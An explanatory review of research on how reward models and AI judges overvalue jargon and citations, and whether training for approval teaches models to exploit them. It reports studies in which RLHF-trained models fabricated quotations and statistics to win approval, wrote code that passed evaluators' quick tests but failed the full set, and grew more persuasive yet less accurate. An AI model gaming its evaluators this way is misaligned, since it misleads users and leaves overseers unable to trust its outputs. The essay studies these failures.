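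Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges. Their preferences differed from people's most on length and vagueness, and less on jargon. Each vagueness pair consisted of a broad overview and a more specific explanation of about the same length, both written by GPT-4o about language-technology research. Three of the researchers acted as the human voters. Reward models preferred the overview in about 61% of these pairs, and their miscalibration was again over 50%. They evidently do not reward technical detail in general, even though they can give too much credit to technical vocabulary.

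### How a slight tilt in votes can grow

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork data to find out where the reward models' preferences came from. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time, compared with 65.5% for answers formatted as lists.

In the Bradley–Terry model, a 54.4% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of $\ln(0.544/0.456) \approx 0.18$ points. That is a small lead, but it can decide a comparison if nothing else separates the answers. Suppose, as an invented example, that all the other differences between two answers change the gap in their scores by a random amount, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $s$. The answer with jargon then gets the higher score with probability

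$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.18}{s}\right)$$

The answer with jargon wins 57% of the time when the two answers differ a lot in other ways ($s = 1$) and 96% of the time when they are nearly identical ($s = 0.1$). The reward model gives jargon the same small bonus in both cases, but it always ranks the higher-scoring answer first, whereas people choosing between nearly identical answers would still split about 54 to 46.

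Jargon doesn't quite fit this account of how a slight tilt could become a strong preference. The reward models chose jargon in 47.5% of the rewritten pairs, which is less than 54.4%, so the result to explain is that people chose it in only 20.9%. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that jargon stood out more in the rewritten pairs than in the training data, where it was mixed with other features. For example, voters may have chosen answers with jargon because they were more informative, despite the wording. A reward model is trained only on which answer won, so it could easily learn to favor the jargon as well.

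That explanation is plausible but unproven. The tilt is also small enough that chance could produce it if fewer than about 500 of the 2,500 pairs differed in jargon. The evidence for exaggeration covers all five features that the researchers studied. On the same rewritten pairs, the average correlation between having more of a feature and winning was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

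### Repair by counterexample

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with more training. They found pairs in the Skywork data in which neither answer used jargon. They had GPT-4o add jargon to the losing answer and left the preference label unchanged. They then trained the models on 750 of these counterexamples and 250 ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena, and did much the same for the other features.

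Average miscalibration across the five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Jargon was one of the clearest successes. The models' skew on jargon fell by 25.8 points (95% confidence interval 12.5 to 39.1) to about 22%, almost the same as people's, and their miscalibration fell by 17.0 points (2.9 to 31.1). Their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

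The repaired models still disagreed with people on at least a third of the jargon pairs. A model that chose the jargon answer at random in 22% of pairs would disagree with people on about 34%. The repair made the models choose jargon about as rarely as people do, but there is little sign that they learned which answers people thought jargon improved. This is unsurprising, because the answer with jargon lost in every counterexample used to train them. A model trained this way might also mark down an answer for using a precise term that a specialist needs.

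The method also requires someone to identify the unwanted feature in advance, and it can overcorrect. Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, although both increases could be due to chance. Before the correction, the models had favored neither feature more than people did.

### Invented references and AI judges

Early tests found that a fake reference could change an AI judge's verdict. In *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), Ye, Wang and colleagues mention an experiment by Chen and colleagues from the same year in which fabricated citations made judges less accurate. In their own test, they had a model add a fake citation to one of two answers and checked whether the judge kept its original verdict. In their example, an answer wrongly puts 3.11 above 3.8 and cites an invented book on "The Art Of Decimal-Comparison".

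Judges sometimes change their verdicts when they see the same pair of answers again, so the result needs a baseline. The table compares how often each judge repeated its verdict on an unchanged pair and on a pair with a fake citation added to one answer.

| Judge | Same verdict, nothing changed | Same verdict, fake citation added | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | −24.4 |
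| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | −13.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 90.4% | 77.9% | −12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | −8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | −5.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | −1.0 |

The citation test used only 150 pairs, so the last two differences could easily be due to chance. The figures also don't show which way the verdicts changed, and some may have turned against an answer because the judge detected a fake citation. But in the examples that Ye and colleagues studied closely, the judge's explanation included the citation as a reason for preferring an answer. Fake books and quotations changed more verdicts than fake web addresses did.

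In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked AI judges to rate models' answers overall and on five criteria, including style and correctness. Across the models they compared, overall ratings correlated almost perfectly with style (0.999) and less closely with correctness (0.88). They also altered one model's answers. Changing an important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%, while making the tone sarcastic lowered it by 96%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since one false statement leaves the rest of an answer intact and sarcasm affects every sentence. But when a serious error lowers the score so little, a wrong answer that looks scholarly could still score well.

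### What AI judges notice in a reference list

These judges are now old, and references can have many problems besides being fake. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou and colleagues had four newer judges (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 30B and Skywork-Critic 70B) compare the same scientific answers that researchers had voted on. The judges could not open the sources.

On the SciArena answers, all four judges favoured diverse sources more strongly than the researchers did. An answer that led by one standard deviation in source diversity was 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points more likely to win with the judges, compared with 1.8 points with the researchers. A similar lead in the number of citations made an answer 12.8 points less likely to win with Skywork-Critic and 2.1 points less likely with Llama, with no significant difference for the other two. As with the human votes,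 these are only correlations.

Hou and colleagues also damaged the reference list of one answer in each of the 169 ResearchQA comparisons, leaving the answer's text unchanged. Replacing the publication years with wrong ones or scrambling the words of the titles lowered the judges' preference for that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points, even though the judges couldn't look up the references.

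It is less clear that the judges checked whether the references were valid. All four took off more points for wrong past years than for future years, although a paper from the future is obviously impossible. Perhaps they recognised some of the papers and knew the right years, but that would not explain why they penalised future years less. Swapping the web addresses, so that titles linked to the wrong papers, lowered an answer's score by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the drop was significant for only two judges.

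Human voters on ResearchQA strongly penalised mismatches between numbered citations and the reference list, but Hou and colleagues did not find this penalty in the AI judges. A judge that reacts to a wrong year can evidently still miss a mismatch that a person can find by checking the reference list.

### Deference or suspicion

A citation can also make a model less willing to accept a claim. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) presents AuthorityBench, a set of 220,564 prompts that combine true and false claims with real and invented citations. The claims cover general knowledge, science, law and medicine. The study's seven models responded to claims rather than scoring answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about AI judges.

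The main measure is the percentage of responses that contain a "hallucination". Another model, Qwen3-8B, is given whether the claim is true and labels each response yes or no. A yes could mean that the response denied a true claim, or that it accepted the claim and added something false, such as details of a nonexistent study, so "error" is a safer word than "hallucination".

The strongest result was for true claims, where adding an invented citation raised errors in all seven models, by 3 to 22 percentage points. The table compares this with the effect of invented citations on errors for false claims.

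| Model | Errors on true claims (points) | Errors on false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +22.3 | fell |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +19.6 | fell |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +15.0 | fell |
| Gemma 4 31B | +10.2 | rose |
| Phi-4 Mini | +3.8 | rose |
| Gemma 3 4B | +3.7 | rose |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +3.2 | about the same |

When claims came with citations, the first three models in the table made more errors on true claims and fewer on false ones, as they would if citations made them doubt the claims. Khurana and colleagues describe models denying correct facts under the pressure of authority, but a model that deferred to citations would accept true claims more readily. In the Gemma and Phi models, errors rose on both kinds of claim, so doubt about cited claims can't alone explain the results.

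Some of this suspicion may have been reasonable, because half of the citations came from a different field than the claim. DeepSeek made errors on 7.0% of legal claims with legal citations and 35.7% of legal claims with citations from other fields. Real citations also raised error rates on true claims in six of the seven models. For GPT-5.4 mini, the increase was 15.6 points, so real citations had most of the effect that invented ones did on that model.

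The paper also says every model did worst on true claims with invented citations, but its figures contradict this. Gemma 3 4B made errors on 24% of those claims and on 42% of false claims with no citation. DeepSeek also did worse on uncited false claims.

An invented article in an obscure journal had about the same effect as one in *Nature*. Models may be influenced by the presence of a citation regardless of the journal's prestige, unlike the mock jurors who relied on a witness's credentials.

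### Warning a judge and asking it to reconsider

The simplest remedy for AI judges that give too much weight to authority cues is to warn them about it. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 pairs of answers to factual questions. A model added invented citations, institutions and scholarly jargon to the wrong answer in each pair, while the right answer was left plain. The judges were given ordinary instructions, a warning about authority cues, or a second step in which they reviewed their first verdict for bias.

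The last column of the table comes from a separate test that drew questions from the same source. In that test, the wrong answers sounded certain, the right answers sounded hesitant, and the judges received no warning.

| Judge | Ordinary instructions | Warned beforehand | Reviewed own verdict | Confident wording instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 92.4% |
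| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 92.8% |

Gemma did no better than chance when the wrong answers had authority cues. The main results do not include accuracy on the same pairs without the cues, so the exact drop is unknown. But the last column suggests that the judges could usually recognise the right answers, and that authority cues reduced their accuracy much more than a confident tone did. Citations, institutions and jargon always appeared together, so the test cannot show which mattered most.

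The warning worked better than the review for every judge, though only slightly for gpt-oss-120b. Claude Opus 4.6 got 106 pairs wrong under ordinary instructions. The review corrected 28 of them, and the warning corrected 62 while introducing about three new mistakes. Yin and colleagues found that the reviewing judge typically identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still called its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. A judge can apparently detect these problems without taking them into account. Similarly, Ye and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 identified authority bias in 84% of cases when asked to look for bias.

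Naming the specific bias also helped. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude to look for "any systematic bias" without saying which, its accuracy rose only to 80.8%. So a developer who doesn't know which cue a model is exploiting would gain less from a review than the table suggests.

A more serious limitation is that the authority cues were always on the wrong answer. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would score 100%, so this test cannot distinguish better judgment from blanket distrust. Many citations in ordinary use are real and helpful, but a strongly warned judge might start to prefer answers without them. The AuthorityBench results make this more plausible, because some models already made more errors on true claims that came with a real citation. A fair test would put the cues on the right answer half the time.

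### Choosing between people and AI judges

AI judges have some clear advantages over people. In the test by Yin and colleagues, a sentence of instructions raised the judges' accuracy by 12 to 24 percentage points, and a developer can add it to every comparison with almost no effort. In Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, making people explain a topic took much more effort and removed only about half of jargon's appeal. The tasks were too different to compare directly, and nobody gave Yin's pairs to people. But on common factual questions, a strong model probably knows more than a typical voter.

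The larger advantage of AI judges is that a program can open every citation and compare it with the claim, whereas people open few. Miroyan and colleagues had a model do this for a sample of Search Arena answers. The judges in these tests did not have access to the sources, which Hou and colleagues recommend giving them.

Replacing human judges with reward models can make judgments of wording worse. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people preferred plain answers by a wide margin, but the four reward models did not. For answers meant for the public, a few ordinary readers would judge wording better than any of those models. They would be a poor guide to whether a technical answer is correct, or to which terms a specialist needs.

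People's mistakes can also cancel out when their judgments are combined. If 25 people judge a pair independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 85% of the time. One reward model asked 25 times gives the same verdict each time. A single careless voter has little influence on a reward model trained on many people's votes, but any mistaken preference that remains affects every answer it scores. The four models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested had all learned from the same data. Several judges from different developers would help only where their biases differ. Hou's four judges disagreed about the number of citations, so combining them might cancel some of that bias, but they all favoured diverse sources more than the SciArena researchers did.

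## What training for approval would do with these signals

Reward models and AI judges can overvalue an authority cue, but that affects the answers people get only if training teaches models to use the cue more. The argument that it would assumes that evaluators tend to prefer answers with citations. A language model can add a citation in a few words, but may be unable to answer a hard question correctly. Because training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, citations would spread to both right and wrong answers. Eventually both would contain citations about equally often, and citations would no longer help tell them apart. Evaluators who hadn't noticed would still reward them.

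Training strengthens whatever came before a high score, so it rewards a citation the model added out of habit as much as one it added because the source backed the claim. The model can therefore learn to produce false signals of quality without intending to deceive anyone.

### A worked example

Developers can also use a reward model without further training. The language model writes several answers, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers call this *best-of-n sampling*. It applies much the same pressure as RLHF, and its effects are easier to calculate.

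All the numbers in this example are invented. A model writes 16 answers to a question, and each answer's score is

$$\text{score} = \text{quality} + 0.5 \times \text{cue}$$

Quality is what the developer wants, and the cue could be the number of citations. Both are normally distributed with an average of zero, and quality has a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how far the best-scoring answer is above the average answer.

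| Standard deviation of cue | Correlation of cue and quality | Gain in quality | Gain in cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1.58 | +0.79 |
| 4 | 0 | +0.79 | +6.32 |
| 4 | −0.6 | −0.22 | +6.13 |

If the program chose by quality alone, the gain in quality would be 1.77. A cue does little harm if it varies no more than quality does. If the cue varies four times as much, half of that gain disappears. If answers with more of the cue also tend to be worse, the program picks answers slightly worse than average, but the developer would still see the score rise by 2.85 points.

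The general formula is

$$\text{gain in quality} = m_n \cdot \frac{\sigma_Q^2 + w\rho\,\sigma_Q\sigma_C}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2 + w^2\sigma_C^2 + 2w\rho\,\sigma_Q\sigma_C}}$$

Here $w$ is the weight on the cue, $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_C$ are the standard deviations of quality and cue, and $\rho$ is their correlation. The square root is the standard deviation of the scores. $m_n$ is the average of the highest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.77 for 16 draws and 2.34 for 64. Selecting from 64 answers instead of 16 therefore makes every gain or loss about a third larger, so stronger selection improves the answers in the first two cases and makes them worse in the third.

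The cue's standard deviation is large because a model can vary its number of citations much more easily than its accuracy. The correlation of −0.6 would fit a model that adds most citations when it knows least. Quality falls only when $\rho$ is below $-\sigma_Q/(w\sigma_C)$, which is −0.5 in the third case. If the cue and quality had equal standard deviations, $\rho$ would have to be below −2, which is impossible. The condition is therefore demanding, because approval has to depend more on the cue than on quality and the cue also has to go with worse answers.

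A cue can lose its value as evidence much more easily. Suppose both standard deviations are 1 and the cue starts out as a good sign, with a correlation of +0.5. The winning answer out of 16 is then 1.67 better than average, a large improvement. But across many questions, the correlation between cue and quality among the winning answers is almost exactly zero. An answer can win through high quality or through a lot of the cue, so winners with less of the cue needed more quality to win. A user who sees only the winners gets better answers but can no longer use a cue such as citations to tell which are good.

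The other assumptions also matter. A fixed weight assumes that evaluators reward the tenth citation as much as the first, but Ding and colleagues found that five citations raised trust hardly more than one did, which would limit how far citations spread. The normal distribution makes extreme answers rare, so if a model occasionally wrote an answer packed with references, such answers would win more often than the formula implies. The 16 answers also have to be independent, because similar answers leave less to choose from. Finally, best-of-n sampling can only pick from what the model already writes, while RLHF changes the model, so RLHF could produce more of the cue than any of the 16 answers had. It could also teach the model to be right more often.

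### Early models that quoted their sources

Developers first rewarded models for giving evidence because they wanted to make judging easier. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web with a simple text browser, save passages as references and write an answer from them. People compared pairs of answers with their references, and a reward model learned from about 16,000 of these comparisons. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest.

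People preferred that answer to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time, and to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions, 75% of the system's answers were true, and every version of WebGPT did better than every version of GPT-3. This supports the objection that correct answers win approval too. However, GPT-3 could not search the web, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from people's preferences.

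In another comparison, the researchers removed all citations and references and asked new people to choose between WebGPT's answers and the highest-voted answers on Reddit. They chose WebGPT's 69% of the time, so the appeal of its answers did not depend on citations.

Nakano and colleagues still thought that citations made WebGPT's answers look more authoritative and might lead users to rely on the answers too much. They also warned that their procedure encouraged the model to cherry-pick references that evaluators would find convincing, even if they didn't reflect the evidence fairly. In its post about WebGPT, OpenAI predicted that a sufficiently capable model would do this and said there were already signs of it. One sign was that WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions in a question. When asked whether a wish would succeed, it answered that a person can make one come true "by the power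 of thought". This is weak evidence of cherry-picking, because a search that repeats a question's assumptions may find pages that share them.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes Google DeepMind's GopherCite. Its software forced every quotation to match the source word for word, so the model could not invent one. Raters judged whether each answer was *plausible*, meaning a reasonable reply, and *supported*, meaning the quotation convinced them the answer was true. On one set of factual questions, 50% of the model's answers passed both tests when it wrote one answer per question, and 80% passed when a reward model picked the best of 64.

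When the researchers gave these raters correct answers with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article as the quotation, only 3.5% of the answers passed both tests, compared with 83.5% when the quotation was a suitable paragraph. The public voters on Search Arena, by contrast, seemed to give irrelevant citations about as much weight as supporting ones. Much of the difference is probably because GopherCite's raters saw the quotation and had to say whether it supported the answer.

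Even so, support was a poor guide to truth on TruthfulQA. Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers there plausible and supported, but only 22.4% were truthful. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. The raters' comments suggest they knew such answers weren't literally true. The requirement to quote a source favored these answers, since few web pages state that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings. The original Gopher, which didn't provide quotations, gave answers that were both truthful and informative 21.2% of the time, compared with 22.2% for GopherCite.

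The reward model received the quotation without the rest of the page, because Menick and colleagues wanted it to have the same information as the raters. It therefore could not penalize a quotation that the next paragraph contradicted. They give the example of an answer that cites one study when several others failed to replicate it. They list this as a limitation but did not measure how often it happened.

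### More approval without more accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for approval makes wrong answers more convincing in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For each question, the first model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run tests on it. None of these evaluators knew whether the output came from a model before or after RLHF.

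The researchers tried two reward models for the questions, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgments of arguments about such passages. Programs earned a reward if they passed the two easiest tests for a problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a couple of simple tests. In the table, approval is how often people considered the output correct. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

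| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (points) | Mistaken judgments | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three. People did not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly more time on programs than before.

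Some of the wrong answers relied on authority cues. In one, the model argued that redirecting money to open-access journals would give publishers more funds. Before training, it offered only general reasoning. After training, it added quotations with named researchers, dates and sums in the billions, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. An evaluator agreed with the answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The sums were about benefits to national economies, not publishers' income, so they would not have supported the answer even if they had been real.

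The trained model's programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. Evaluators could not follow them and had to rely on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, a program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full test set. The earlier, more readable program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's tests immediately.

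A method that examines a model's internal activity had detected programs from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on the programs from Wen's model. One possible reason is that Wen's model did not intend to deceive, so nothing in its internal activity marked the programs as tricks.

### A dispute about the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found serious problems in the question-answering part. The software cut each passage to a few hundred tokens (pieces of words) before giving it to the model, and in about 86–88% of cases the shortened text didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models never received the passage. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned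 to choose the same letter for about 98% of questions.

In the worked example's terms, the standard deviation of quality was close to zero. The model could usually get the right answer only by luck, and the reward model could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so training could only improve how the argument sounded.

Chandna and colleagues then trained a newer model with the full passages, using the Chatbot Arena reward model, and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. It stayed near 50% when they again cut the newer model's passages short and withheld them from the reward model, so the gain depended on access to the passages. Training for approval made answers more accurate when the model could find the truth and the reward model could recognize it, which is the best evidence here for the objection that correct answers also win approval.

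The critique covers only one of the three settings in full. In the programming task, the software truncated about a third of the problems, and a length limit may have encouraged dense code. But in the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. In a reply on the same page, Wen's team argue that truncation is common in popular training software and that they withheld the passage because real evaluators don't have time to read long documents.

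The reply is somewhat persuasive, since people judging a technical answer often know as little about the subject as that reward model knew about the passage. But developers would rarely train a model on questions it has no way to answer. The original experiment shows that people accept more wrong answers after this kind of training, but it doesn't show that ordinary RLHF has the same effect.

Chandna and colleagues did not ask people to judge their model's answers, so its remaining mistakes may have become more persuasive even though its accuracy rose. Suppose, for illustration, that the share of its wrong answers people accepted rose by as much as in the original study, from 46.7% to 70.2%. Out of 100 answers, people would accept about 24 of the 51 wrong ones when accuracy was 49%, and about 20 of the 28 wrong ones when accuracy was 72%. They would accept fewer wrong answers overall but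 would be more likely to accept any given one.

### Training to persuade

In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about a political issue, and the researchers measured how far their opinions moved. One method for making the chatbots more persuasive used a reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the program sent the one with the highest prediction. This is best-of-n sampling, with predicted belief change as the score.

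With two open models from Meta, this moved opinions 2.32 percentage points further than ordinary replies did, and the models made 1.15 more fact-checkable claims per conversation. The number of claims seemed to matter in other comparisons too. Of eight persuasion strategies, an instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 points compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to persuade. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when it followed this instruction and fewer than 10 otherwise. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so 25 claims would mean one about every 20 seconds, too fast for anyone to check.

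Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the claims' accuracy and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive consistently made them less accurate. So selecting for an effect on people produced more apparent evidence but made it less reliable, roughly as the argument predicts.

However, the number of claims is unlikely to be the main reason the reward model worked. Across strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. This is only a correlation, but at that rate, 1.15 extra claims would add about 0.35 points, or 15% of the increase. The rest may have come from better arguments or a more suitable tone.

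A claim can also be evidence as well as an authority cue. If it is true and relevant, a reader should take it into account, and ten good reasons give her more cause to change her mind than two. The researchers also set out to make these models persuasive, whereas most developers ask evaluators which answer is better. The study shows what happens when developers reward persuasion, which ordinary preference votes do only in part.

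### Rewards for citations that support the claim

Another objection is that developers can check citations with software instead of relying on voters. Several recent projects do this during training.

*DR Tulu* (2025), a project on training models to do extended research, describes a reward with two parts. The first is the share of cited sources that exist in the material the system retrieved, which penalizes fabricated citations. For the second, an AI judge compares each claim in the answer with the passages cited for it. The claim scores 1 if the passages fully support it, 0.5 if they partly do and 0 if they don't. A claim without a citation scores 1 if it doesn't need one and 0 if it does.

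Suppose an answer makes four claims. The sources fully support two, which score 1 each, and partly support a third, which scores 0.5. The fourth needs a citation but has none, so it scores 0. Attaching a real but irrelevant page to the fourth claim might have won over voters, but the claim would still score 0. The first part of the reward is less strict. An answer with no citations scores 0 on it, but adding a single real citation raises the score to 1, even if the citation is irrelevant. If a developer used only that part, a model could satisfy it with citations that don't support its claims.

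The reward in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) depends on the answer being right as well. A statement that contains the known correct answer earns 0.5 if its citation is correct, loses 0.5 if the citation is incorrect and gets nothing otherwise. If a missing citation counts as "otherwise", a citation with probability $p$ of being correct is worth

$$0.5p - 0.5(1-p) = p - 0.5$$

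on average, so adding one pays only if it is more likely than not to be correct. A wrong answer earns no credit for its citation, however good the source. This directly protects the link between citations and correct answers, but it works only for questions whose answers the developer already knows.

Other projects train models to find the right source or repair a bad citation. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trained a small model on 350 passages from published papers. The model searched for papers and earned a reward if it chose the one the author had cited. The author's choice is a reasonable but imperfect guide, since another paper may support the claim equally well and authors sometimes cite papers that don't support their claims. *FineRef* (2026) rewards a model for identifying errors in its own citations and for improving them. Rewarding only improvement would favour poor first attempts followed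 by good corrections, so *FineRef* also rewards good first attempts.

These methods deal with fabricated citations fairly well. But the developer depends on an AI judge to catch real sources that don't support the claim, and training against any judge reinforces the answers that judge wrongly accepts. A model could learn to exaggerate what its sources show while staying within what the judge accepts.

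Checking that a source supports a claim also doesn't show whether the source is right or whether other sources disagree. GopherCite's answer about Red Bull would pass a check that only compared the claim with the quotation. Nakano and colleagues suggested training a second model to look for evidence against an answer, as did Menick and colleagues. Palod and colleagues found that two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, which gives that idea some support.

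### Whether training increases jargon

The argument holds only if evaluators reward the cue, and they often don't reward jargon. People usually rate needlessly difficult writing lower, and in the test by Bharadwaj and colleagues they chose the plain version of an answer about four times out of five. If evaluators penalize jargon, selecting for their approval removes it.

Penalizing these signals also reduces the gain in quality. In the first row of the worked example, changing the weight from 0.5 to −0.5 leaves the gain at 1.58 instead of 1.77, because the score still depends partly on something other than quality. For example, an evaluator who dislikes technical terms may reject the more precise of two answers.

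Training also follows the reward model's scores, not the judgments of the people it learned from. The reward models in the same test favored jargon more often than people did, but even before the researchers retrained them, they scored the jargon higher in slightly under half of the pairs. They would therefore probably not push a model strongly toward or away from jargon.

The most direct test would be to count technical terms and citations in a model's answers before and after RLHF, and check whether accuracy also improved. The closest measurements concern other features. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) identified words that human feedback had probably made more common in AI writing, then asked people to choose between texts with more and fewer of these words. Participants chose the text with more of them 52.4% of the time.

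The paper calls this preference highly significant, but the evidence is weaker than that. The simple test treats all 4,038 choices as independent, although the same people made many of them. The paper's regression does allow for differences between people, but it tests whether the percentage differs from zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so

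$$z = \frac{52.4 - 50}{1.6} \approx 1.5$$

which is not statistically significant. The preference may be real, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

People also seemed to turn against a word they had noticed. When the text with more of these words contained "nuanced", they chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for other pairs. The researchers had not planned this comparison. If the result holds up, it suggests a natural limit on how far a cue can spread, since readers may start to reject a word once they know it as a sign of AI writing. Readers can notice an overused word much more easily than a citation that doesn't support its claim.

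*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. On ten essay topics, formatting features such as headings and lists fell from 28 to 5, and long dashes fell from 0.49 per 1,000 words to none. An OpenAI model used 14 dashes per 1,000 words. The paper concludes that RLHF can amplify or suppress the same habit, depending on the developer. This result is tentative because the before-and-after comparison covered one small model and ten topics, and the assistant version had probably gone through other training besides RLHF. Still, it is a reason not to assume that training for approval changes every model's style in the same way.

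### Stronger models

Researchers have observed that selection by a reward model can make weak models more convincing without making them more accurate, and that selection for persuasion can reduce accuracy. They have also seen accuracy rise during training for approval when the model had the information it needed. Nakano and colleagues predicted in 2021 that models would learn to choose real but one-sided sources because evaluators find them convincing, and this is still mostly a prediction.

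Training for approval could lead a more capable model to use these signals either less or more. Such a model gets more questions right, and authority cues help less with those, but it is also better at writing a convincing case for a wrong answer. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the reward model added 0.63 points to the persuasiveness of leading commercial models, compared with 2.32 for open ones. The researchers suggest that the commercial models wrote more similar replies, which left less to choose between. That would limit the effect of best-of-n sampling, but not necessarily of training that changes the model itself. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in such training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, whereas a tenfold increase in a model's computing power went with an increase of only about 1.6 points.

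The source of the approval may matter as much as the strength of the model. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for user feedback has already led some commercial systems to mislead people. They are more sceptical that this happens with paid annotators, who have instructions to follow and can take time to check an answer.

The risk is probably greatest on questions that a strong model can't answer reliably and evaluators can't check, such as an open problem in medicine. The model's answers then differ little in quality, or differ in ways that nobody can score, while citations and technical detail remain easy to add. The truncated passages in Wen's experiment accidentally created this situation. A better test would give a current model hard questions with known answers, train it on the approval of non-experts, and have specialists check its accuracy and sources before and after training.
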